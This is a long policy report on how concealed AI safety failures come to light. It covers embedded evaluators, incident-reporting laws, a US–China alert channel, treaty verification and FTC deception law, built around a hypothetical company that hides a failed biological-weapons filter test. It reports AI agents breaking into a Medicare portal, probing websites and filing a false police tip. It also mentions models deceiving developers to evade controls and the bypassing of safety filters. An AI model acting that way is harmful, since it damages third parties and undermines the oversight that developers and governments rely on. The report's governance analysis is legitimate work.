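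OpenAI was, however, talking to other parts of the Australian government. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Altman in California in early September to discuss collaboration on advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. By then, OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for weeks, and the company had apparently not yet sent its email. Marles later said Altman didn't mention the breach, according to Guardian reporting cited by Bot Mutiny.

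No public evidence shows that Altman knew about the breach at the time. If he did, his silence would be much like that of the company with the broken filter, because Australia was considering how to work with OpenAI and had no other practical way to learn of the breach. If he didn't, nobody deceived Marles on purpose, but Australia still didn't know about the breach. A company can't negotiate honestly about safety unless its security team tells its negotiators what it has found.

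OpenAI also published six reports of misbehaving models on 16 September, six days after its email, but none mentioned the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* points out that OpenAI's framework has a slower reporting process for incidents affecting outsiders, to protect security. That is a fair reason to delay publication, but it doesn't explain the earlier delay in telling the victim.

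Anthropic's timing raises a smaller question of the same kind. It found the false tip on 28 September, Dario Amodei signed the White House accord the next day, and the company briefed the White House on the government cases on 9 October. But the accord has no rule on sharing incidents, and Anthropic had already reported more serious incidents, so taking a few days to confirm the facts was hardly bad faith.

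On 6 October Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, also told the Australian committee that the company had searched for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none. Nothing published since contradicts him. But Anthropic had by then found cases on American government websites, which it made public three days later. The committee was trying to judge how common such behaviour was, so a fuller answer would have mentioned that other cases existed, even if the details had to wait.

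### How did the facts come out?

The table compares the cases with reasonably clear dates. Its last column separates withholding from late detection.

| Case | Main route of discovery | Time until the others knew | Time the party knew and stayed silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk outbreak | Defectors, then an official admission | 13 years | Nearly all of it |
| Chernobyl explosion | Radiation monitors abroad | Under 3 days | Nearly all of it |
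| SARS in Guangdong | Unofficial reports, then official confirmation | 87 days | About 2 weeks |
| Iraq's earlier biological programme | Import records, then a defector | About 4 years | All of it |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro safety report | Outsiders who expected a report | 22 days | Unclear |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's own review | 84 days | At least 29 days |
| False police tip | Anthropic's own review | 81 days | 9 days |

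Outside measurement exposed hidden dangers by far the fastest, but it works only if the danger leaves a trace that somebody is watching for. AI agents sometimes leave one. According to Bot Mutiny, Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, saw agents it linked to OpenAI probing an Australian health institute and two American websites in May and June. OpenAI didn't notify the institute until 24 September because it judged the activity to be below its disclosure threshold. In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, the traces were on the victims' own servers, but nobody recognised them. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it.

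Insiders revealed what no monitor could have shown, such as the purpose of Biopreparat and the true number of patients in a military hospital. They took great risks to do so, and other governments had to wait until an insider decided to speak. Jiang wrote his letter within days of the minister's false figures, but Pasechnik did not defect until ten years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

In 1995, inspectors in Iraq correctly inferred a biological weapons program from records showing far more growth medium than any innocent purpose could explain. In 2002, they had only gaps in the records, and other governments guessed at the explanation. An auditor who finds that a company's test results are missing should therefore try to find out whether the company ran the tests before concluding that the model failed them.

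OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reviews produced the most detail about the AI incidents, including facts that nobody outside could have discovered. They are also the hardest evidence to check, because a company chooses where to search and what to count as an incident. A developer that never searched its records would have no late discoveries to admit and might appear safer than either company. The table shows delays partly because these two companies searched and then published dates.

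The whole set of cases has the same problem, because the table can include only secrets that eventually came out. It also leaves out the many warnings that arrived promptly and caused no scandal. A handful of famous failures therefore can't show how often parties hide dangers, whether AI companies do it more than governments, or which route uncovers the largest share. They also can't show that the treaties adopted after Chernobyl and SARS made countries more honest, which would require comparing how countries reported similar events before and after the treaties.

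The cases can still help predict how the rivals might learn about the broken filter. The rivals can't measure the flaw from outside, and the company doesn't need a review to find a flaw it already knows about. Unless the company decides to tell them, they will probably have to wait for an employee to speak up or an auditor to read the test results. Otherwise they may find out when somebody uses the trick on their own models.

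## Which arrangements would bring withheld information to light?

Employees and auditors are more likely to reveal the broken filter if the parties have arranged for such disclosures beforehand. Nobody outside the company knows the test took place, so outsiders can't ask for the result or notice that it is missing.

### What can evaluators inside a company find and publish?

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with close to an employee's access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a company might want one because publishing some safety information would help attackers or competitors. The evaluator can instead see that information privately and publish their own conclusions.

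Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the definition. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues.

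Evaluators with this access could probably find the filter result without knowing that it existed. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. METR could therefore report that the filter fails without publishing the prompts that defeat it.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. This means Anthropic could most easily silence the specialists best qualified to recognise a broken biological-weapons filter. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

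OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as the four assessors on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models. The table shows what would probably happen if either company had a result like the one in the example.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Would it find the result? | What could keep the result out of its report |
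|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Probably | Narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | If the chapter or its evidence mentions it | Anthropic's refusal to approve publication |
| METR at OpenAI | One very large training run, and the monitoring of models | Only by chance | Redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Only by chance | Redactions, or OpenAI's refusal to confirm what staff said |
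| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Only by chance | Redactions, and a ban on results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | Only by chance | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, starting in early December. OpenAI approves each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the broken filter belonged to an unreleased model,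 the committee would therefore learn about it without the rivals finding out.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the agreement's terms, under which OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". That rule would help bring a failed test to light. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers of its report would at least learn that something was missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

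Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Staff might well discuss a failed test there before anyone writes a report. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

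Access doesn't guarantee that evaluators will notice what matters. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong. Evaluators could easily miss a single failed test in that much material.

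### How much can a company redact before a report stops being useful?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest test so far. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

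Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the study was separate from the embedding arrangement in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

Even with the redactions, METR exposed something close to a half-truth that nobody could have discovered from Anthropic's public report alone. In that report, released in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in a private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely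 too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies should publish the evidence itself. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so the public has to trust an auditor's judgement. This is a strong objection to redacting evidence about loss of control. It matters less for the broken filter, because an expert with the right prompts can repeat the test and get a clear answer.

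Companies may also ask for delay. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before publication. Delay makes sense for a filter flaw, since an early report could help attackers. But rivals with the same flaw need to know while the first company is still making repairs, and none of the published terms seems to let an evaluator warn them. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it found a way around one company's safeguards that also worked on the other's, its duty of confidentiality would probably keep it from saying so. The contracts could permit a short private warning that names only the type of safeguard.

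A company can also leave. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which each company had a "silent exit option". A company that leaves unannounced avoids the suspicion that an open refusal would cause. Allowing this may be justified to get companies to join a first trial, but a permanent scheme should announce departures.

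### What must a developer report by law?

Under a reporting law, the developer itself has to report the result, so an evaluator doesn't have to find it by chance. But most of these laws apply only after something has gone badly wrong.

| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
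| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are small for the companies concerned. California's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that.

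California's short list of critical safety incidents covers deaths and injuries that follow from the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The broken filter fits none of these categories. OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal and Anthropic's false police tip probably don't either, since nobody was hurt.

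The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a wider definition, which also counted a critical failure of a developer's technical controls if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The broken filter might well have qualified. Later amendments rewrote the bill to largely follow California's law.

The EU's definition is open to dispute. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly" leads to:

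- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

If an AI agent breaks into a server and copies files, a company can argue that nobody suffered serious harm, while a regulator can argue that the agent violated people's right to data protection. The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before its release, so a developer might say that an accident during testing falls outside the law. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets firmer deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the type of harm, but it doesn't settle what counts as harm.

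The rules about releasing a model are more likely to apply to the company with the broken filter. California requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. The developer may redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. California also prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a summary that praised the filter but omitted the failed test would be hard to defend.

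The EU's code goes a little further. Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, and update it if the signatory learns something that undermines the report's conclusions. The AI Office would then know about the filter, but the company's rivals still might not. Both sets of rules could be too slow for the talks, because the company meets its rivals a week after the test and may not release the model for months.

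Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor can find a failed test that doesn't meet any definition of an incident. But the audit might come eleven months after the test, and an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own procedures could pass over a bad result that the company had filed correctly.

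### Can employees and intermediaries pass on a warning?

The employees who ran the filter test already know what an evaluator would have to search for. California's law protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The testers would probably qualify, but a contractor probably wouldn't, and neither would a salesperson who saw the result by accident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

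EU whistleblower protection has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. An employee would have a stronger case for protection if the company had left the failed test out of its report to the AI Office, because the flaw alone might not violate the Act.

These laws protect employees who warn the authorities, but an employee who called a rival's safety team would risk a lawsuit for revealing confidential information, even though the rival could act on the warning fastest. Talking to an embedded evaluator may not be safe either. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The station also reported that OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.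 Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make colleagues more cautious about speaking up.

A trusted intermediary can pass on a warning without exposing its source. The Frontier Model Forum does part of this job for its members, but a company has to decide to use the channel, and the company in the example has decided not to. Aviation has a scheme that doesn't depend on the employer. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, and it removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The US Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days.

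An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system could receive the tester's report and tell every developer that a common type of filter fails, without naming the company. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because there are only a few frontier developers and perhaps five people at the company have seen the result. The intermediary could reduce the risk of exposing the tester by first confirming the flaw on public models and then presenting it as its own discovery.

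### What would the US–China incident channel need?

A government can't pass on what its companies haven't told it. If OpenAI's model had broken into a Chinese health portal instead of an Australian one, and the delay in reporting it had been as long as the one over Medicare, the US government could have spent most of the summer with a working channel to Beijing but no knowledge of the break-in.

The United States appears to have no general federal law requiring AI companies to report incidents to the federal government. The White House said in October that companies must notify those affected, but a company can do that without telling the government. State laws fill part of the gap. California may forward the reports it receives to the federal government, though a report that takes 15 days to reach the state is already late for an emergency. Since November 2025, China has required network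 operators to report major cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within an hour. Those rules would probably cover an AI agent's attack on a Chinese network, but not a failed safety test.

The channel needs a definition of an incident, and the two governments could agree on one that includes some test results. For example, they might define an incident as an event or test in which an AI system causes serious harm, acts outside its operators' control, or proves to have a dangerous ability that its safeguards don't contain. The third case would cover the broken filter.

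They also need a threshold, or officials will either send hundreds of minor alerts or hold back a serious one while they argue about it. The World Health Organization's rules offer a model. A country answers four questions about an outbreak: whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Two positive answers oblige the country to notify the organisation. An AI version could ask three:

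1. Could the harm be serious?
2. Did a safeguard fail in a way that its developer didn't expect?
3. Could the same thing happen to systems in the other country?

The filter result would get three positive answers, assuming Chinese developers use similar filters. A jailbreak that made a chatbot swear would get at most two, so the governments might require a positive answer to the first question and to one of the others.

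Finally, each government should name contacts who are available at any hour and have authority to act. The World Health Organization's members already have such contact points for outbreaks. Without a named contact, an alert could end up in a general inbox, as OpenAI's warning to Australia did. Contacts must also be willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A technical contact on each side might be easier to reach in a political crisis than a minister. The first alert could be short, naming the systems at risk and what to do about them. Details could follow as the facts became clear.

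### How would an AI treaty check what a government declares?

An incident channel depends on governments choosing to use it, and a government that was secretly breaking a treaty would not. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with much stronger checks. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The paper estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about four times the proposed limit.

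The governments would start by finding the chips, using a combination of manufacturers' records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and *challenge inspections*, in which one side demands to see a particular site. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how a data centre could account for its chips' time. Suppose a facility runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Inspectors confirm that 7 million of these were spent answering users' questions, which leaves 200,000 unexplained. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of about 3 × 10²³ operations could fit in the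 unexplained time. This accounting would rule out a banned run at that site, but not a smaller one that needed approval.

Inspectors could confirm the 7 million hours by rerunning a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also limit how much data flows in and out of each group of chips, because training a large model across many groups requires a lot of data to flow between them, while answering questions requires little.

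Some of these tools exist today. Inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras almost immediately if governments let them in. Interviews and whistleblower programmes have a long history in arms control. Scher and Thiergart expected most of the other methods to need years of research. How quickly a chip responds to servers in known places can show roughly where it is. Nvidia announced optional software for locating its chips in December 2025, but a government determined to cheat might tamper with the chips. There seems to be no data centre that both Washington and Beijing trust.

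The most ambitious proposal is a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, a secure processor attached to each AI chip that records or limits what the chip does and shuts it down if someone tampers with it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival countries could each supply one of two processors that must agree, so neither has to trust the other's. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested 1 in 1,000, the chance of catching at least one device from a batch of 1,000 sabotaged ones would be

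1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

For 3,000 sabotaged devices the chance rises to 95 per cent, but for 100 it is under 10 per cent. Sampling thus protects fairly well against a secret training project, which needs thousands of chips. It does little against the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised device may be enough. Aarne and Petrie therefore treat it as one of several layers of checks.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists what such a system could still miss. Smuggled chips may have no records. Governments may refuse to open military data centres or classified research programmes, and a country with nothing to hide there would struggle to prove it. Better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Estimates range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 each year, so a fixed limit on training quickly becomes less effective unless the treaty also restricts research.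 A government also can't prove that it has deleted a dangerous model, because it could have kept a copy on a few hard drives.

None of the checks on chips would reveal the broken filter. The test might have taken one machine an afternoon, and it would look to an inspector like ordinary use of the model. Interviews could reveal the broken filter if inspectors were allowed to ask about safety failures as well as training runs. Tests of the model by outsiders could too, but they involve most of the secrets that companies want to protect.

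### How can a check confirm a claim without exposing a secret?

Suppose the company now claims that its filter works. Its rivals want to test the filter with their own attack prompts without revealing them, and the company doesn't want to hand over its model. The two sides could use a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a processor that runs only code they have both approved. Some of Nvidia's AI chips already have one.

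1. The company computes a digital fingerprint of the model and filter and gives it to the rivals. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the files, but any change to them would change it.
2. The rivals pick 300 attack prompts at random from a large collection.
3. Both sides approve a short program that runs the prompts, judges whether each answer is dangerous, and reports only the number of failures.
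4. The company and the rivals send their files to the sealed processor in encrypted form. The processor certifies that the model matches the fingerprint and that it ran the approved program.
5. The processor reports, say, "4 failures out of 300". The rivals never see the model, and the company never sees the prompts.

If the filter let through 1 per cent of the attacks in the collection, the chance that it would block all 300 tested would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Blocking all 300 would therefore be good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. When the company releases the model, an auditor can check that its fingerprint matches that of the one tested, so the company can't submit a safe version and sell another.

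The sealed processor has to be secure, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could resist a determined government. Companies that mainly fear losing trade secrets to one another could accept more risk. A bigger problem is that the check tests only the prompts the rivals supply. If the company's trick isn't among them, the company could prove that its filter stops all 300 attacks without revealing that the trick still gets past it.

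The parties could reduce this problem by registering safety tests before running them. Leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials since 2005, partly because drug companies had left unfavourable results unpublished. An AI developer could give each planned test a number and lodge a sealed description with an auditor. If the developer's safety report covered twelve tests and the register listed thirteen, everyone would know that a result was missing. The auditor could then open the sealed description and ask for the missing result.

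A company could still run a test without registering it, and a test that takes an afternoon leaves little trace. But an employee who knew about it would have a clear violation to report, and wouldn't first have to persuade anyone that the result was dangerous.

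## What can be done to a party that withholds?

If the register lists a thirteenth test and the company refuses to disclose the result, the other parties can respond in several ways, from asking about it privately to leaving the talks. The table lists the main responses in order of severity.

| Response | Who can use it | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Private request | Any party | Nothing |
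| Formal consultation | Parties to an agreement that provides for it | A specific concern and the reason for it |
| Reciprocal withholding | Any party that hasn't promised to share | Nothing, though a mistake could start a feud |
| Exclusion from shared information | The members of a sharing scheme | Whatever the scheme's rules require |
| Public naming | Anyone free to publish the facts | Facts that would survive a denial or a libel suit |
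| Legal action | Regulators, and any customer, investor or state with a legal claim | Usually that the claim is more likely true than not; for bad faith between states, "clear and convincing evidence" |
| Suspension of an agreement | The other parties to a binding agreement | A serious breach |
| Withdrawal | Any party, if the agreement allows it | Usually only notice, sometimes with reasons |

A more severe response doesn't always require more proof. A party usually has the right to leave an agreement, but to suspend it, the party has to show that someone else broke it. This may tempt a party with weak evidence to leave when asking a question would have been enough.

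### What can the parties do without a court?

A private request takes almost no effort, and it lets an innocent party explain itself without embarrassment. If a rival asks in writing whether any test has defeated the filter, a refusal to answer will look suspicious, and a lie may be a misrepresentation that the rivals can sue over.

Formal consultation adds a deadline for answering. Scher and colleagues note that under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government has at most ten days to answer another government's request for clarification. The AI companies have published no such procedure, but they could add one to a sharing agreement in a few lines.

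Reciprocal withholding is lawful in most current AI talks, because nobody has a legal duty to share, but it can backfire. In the earlier example of two companies with the same flaw, a warning was worth $15 million to each. If B punishes A by withholding its next warning, B also loses its own $15 million benefit. B would do better to withhold things that help A without reducing the shared danger, such as testing tools or its engineers' time.

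Exclusion from a sharing scheme has the same drawback, since an excluded company may still be running a model with a flaw that everyone else has fixed. The members should therefore keep sending it urgent warnings. They also need a fair procedure for expulsion, because a company could call its expulsion an illegal boycott. In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that expelling a member from a buying cooperative does not automatically break antitrust law, unless the cooperative has market power or controls something its members need to compete. The Frontier Model Forum includes most of the leading American developers, so its lawyers would have to take that exception seriously.

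Public naming works only if people believe the accuser. A rival has a motive to exaggerate, and even outside evaluators face suspicion. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) reports that sceptics say Anthropic's competitors would not accept METR as an evaluator because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. An accuser can reduce this problem by publishing a fact anyone can check, such as "The register lists thirteen tests and the report describes twelve", and not commenting on the company's motives.

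### What can a deceived state do about a treaty?

Article 49 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state treat its consent to a treaty as invalid if another negotiating state's fraud induced it to conclude the treaty. Suppose two governments agree to limit the size of their AI models after one assures the other that it has none above the limit, while secretly running one. That assurance is fraudulent. The International Law Commission, which drafted the convention, took fraud to include deceitful conduct as well as false statements, so a deliberate half-truth would probably count. It is less clear whether silence alone would, and the question remains open because no court appears to have annulled a treaty under Article 49.

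A state that can't prove fraud may be able to use Article 48, on error. It applies when a state was wrong about a fact that was essential to its consent, even if nobody misled it on purpose. It doesn't help a state that had good reason to suspect the truth, so a government that had seen signs of a secret model and never asked about it would have a weak case.

An invalid treaty has no legal force. Article 69 (FCDO, 1980) lets the deceived state demand that the other side restore the position that would have existed without the treaty. A state that committed fraud can't make the same demand. This remedy might recover equipment, but it couldn't make the other side unlearn safety research that the deceived state had shared in reliance on the treaty.

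Invalidity might suit the deceiver, because it would free both governments from the limit. If the concealment continued after the treaty took effect and broke one of its terms, the deceived state could instead keep the treaty in force and invoke Article 60, which covers *material breach*. This means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If a treaty limited training and required governments to declare their chips, a secret data centre would be a material breach, but submitting a minor incident report a day late would not.

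In a treaty between two states, the victim of a material breach may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. For example, it could stop sending its own test results while both sides kept to the limit on training. In a treaty with more members, the FCDO text gives the others three options:

- all of them together may suspend or end the treaty, either for the violator alone or for everyone;
- a state that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator;
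- any other member may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every member's position.

A secret training project would probably justify the last of these, because no government could safely keep to a limit while another raced ahead.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets a slow procedure for suspending or ending a treaty over a breach. The injured party must notify the other parties in writing and normally wait three months before acting, or less in cases of special urgency. If any party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement, and if they haven't reached one after another 12 months, any of them can begin conciliation. Since the United States hasn't joined the convention and China rejected the article on conciliation when it joined, an AI treaty would need its own rules on breach, which Article 60 allows.

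A state should also complain promptly, because it can lose its rights if it learns of a deception and carries on as though nothing had happened. Greece faced a related difficulty in the dispute over Macedonia's name, when it argued that Macedonia's breaches justified its objection to Macedonia joining NATO in 2008. The International Court of Justice found only one breach, the use of a banned symbol in 2004. It held that this breach wasn't material and that Greece hadn't shown its objection was a response to it.

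Even a state that wins in court may receive little. In the *Pulp Mills* case, the court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform, but it gave no remedy beyond declaring the breach.

### How would the proposed AI treaty respond to concealment?

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would forbid governments to deliberately conceal their activities from other members' satellites and similar monitoring. A government with a concern would notify the government it suspected and the treaty's Executive Council. The suspected government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If that didn't settle the matter, the council could order an inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

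If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips, and military strikes on data centres.

The procedure has a serious weakness at the inspection stage. The council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own site unless the accused government had to abstain.

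Force would be easier to use. A government could act alone if it had "credible evidence" that somebody was building superintelligence in breach of the treaty's main limits, or was about to. The council would review the action afterwards. Except in an emergency, the government would first have to try measures such as sanctions. Its action would have to be proportionate, and it would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. A government could treat concealment as evidence of a violation that justifies force, although concealment is not itself on the list of such violations.

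The United States and its allies made a similar inference about Iraq before invading it in 2003. Scher and colleagues think an open threat of force is central to deterring violations, and a government that waited for certainty might act too late. This is a good argument for fast inspections, but a weaker one for letting one government go to war on evidence that might not meet the International Court of Justice's standard for finding bad faith.

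A government could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to spend that time removing or disabling its large clusters of AI chips, and the other members could still use force against it later. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only four months, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. Finke is concerned that members might need to respond to an outsider that was catching up. A short period also helps an honest member that discovers cheating, but it lets a cheating member leave before inspectors finish.

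Withdrawal clauses often don't settle whether a state has left. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, despite the sanctions that followed.

### Can a broken safety promise count as deception?

Companies don't sign treaties, but in the United States a voluntary promise to the public can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

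Suppose the company advertises that its filter stops people from getting help with biological weapons, even though its own testers have already defeated the filter. The FTC would have a good case, because the advertisement makes a specific claim that the company knows is wrong. The company might reply that subscribers choose a chatbot for its price and abilities and don't care about the filter. But the FTC normally presumes that an express claim in an advertisement matters to customers.

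The FTC can also act against a company that breaks a promise to follow a voluntary code. When seven AI companies made safety commitments at the White House in 2023, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) pointed out that the FTC had brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary scheme for protecting Europeans' data. The FTC looks at the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so vague wording doesn't always protect a company.

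It is less clear whether this applies to the White House Accord of September 2026, because the accord's wording is weak. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" set up the four layers of control. The word "will" appears only in the promise to meet regularly.

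But the accord also says that the companies "are committed to doing this", and Mark Zuckerberg presented it to the public as a commitment. In a post that The Western Journal reproduced, he wrote that it "should give people more confidence" in the technology. That would help the FTC argue that the signatories wanted customers to rely on the accord.

The FTC's clearest case would be against a company that signed the accord, told customers that an independent auditor checked its controls, and never hired one. A company that hired a lenient auditor would be much harder to pursue, because the accord sets no standard for audits. The accord also sets no deadline, so a company could say for some time that it was still setting up its controls. According to Hindustan Times, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the ceremony but didn't sign, so the FTC couldn't accuse their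 companies of breaking the accord.

None of this applies to the company's silence at the original meeting, because the rivals weren't there as customers. Deception law could punish the company for what it told the public about its filter, and that might reveal the test result, but it wouldn't give the rivals a right to hear about the flaw in time.

The FTC is already looking at safety claims. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that on 14 October 2026 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each demand more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, and the agency plans to make executives testify. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that Trump and the FTC's chairman have promised to enforce existing law strictly. As of early December, the FTC does not seem to have filed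 a complaint against either company.

### How much would a deceptive company lose?

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception under Section 5. In most cases, the company settles and promises not to mislead people again. In 2014, for example, 14 companies settled charges that they had falsely claimed to take part in a data-protection scheme, and none paid a fine. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the FTC has also had to use a slower procedure to recover customers' money.

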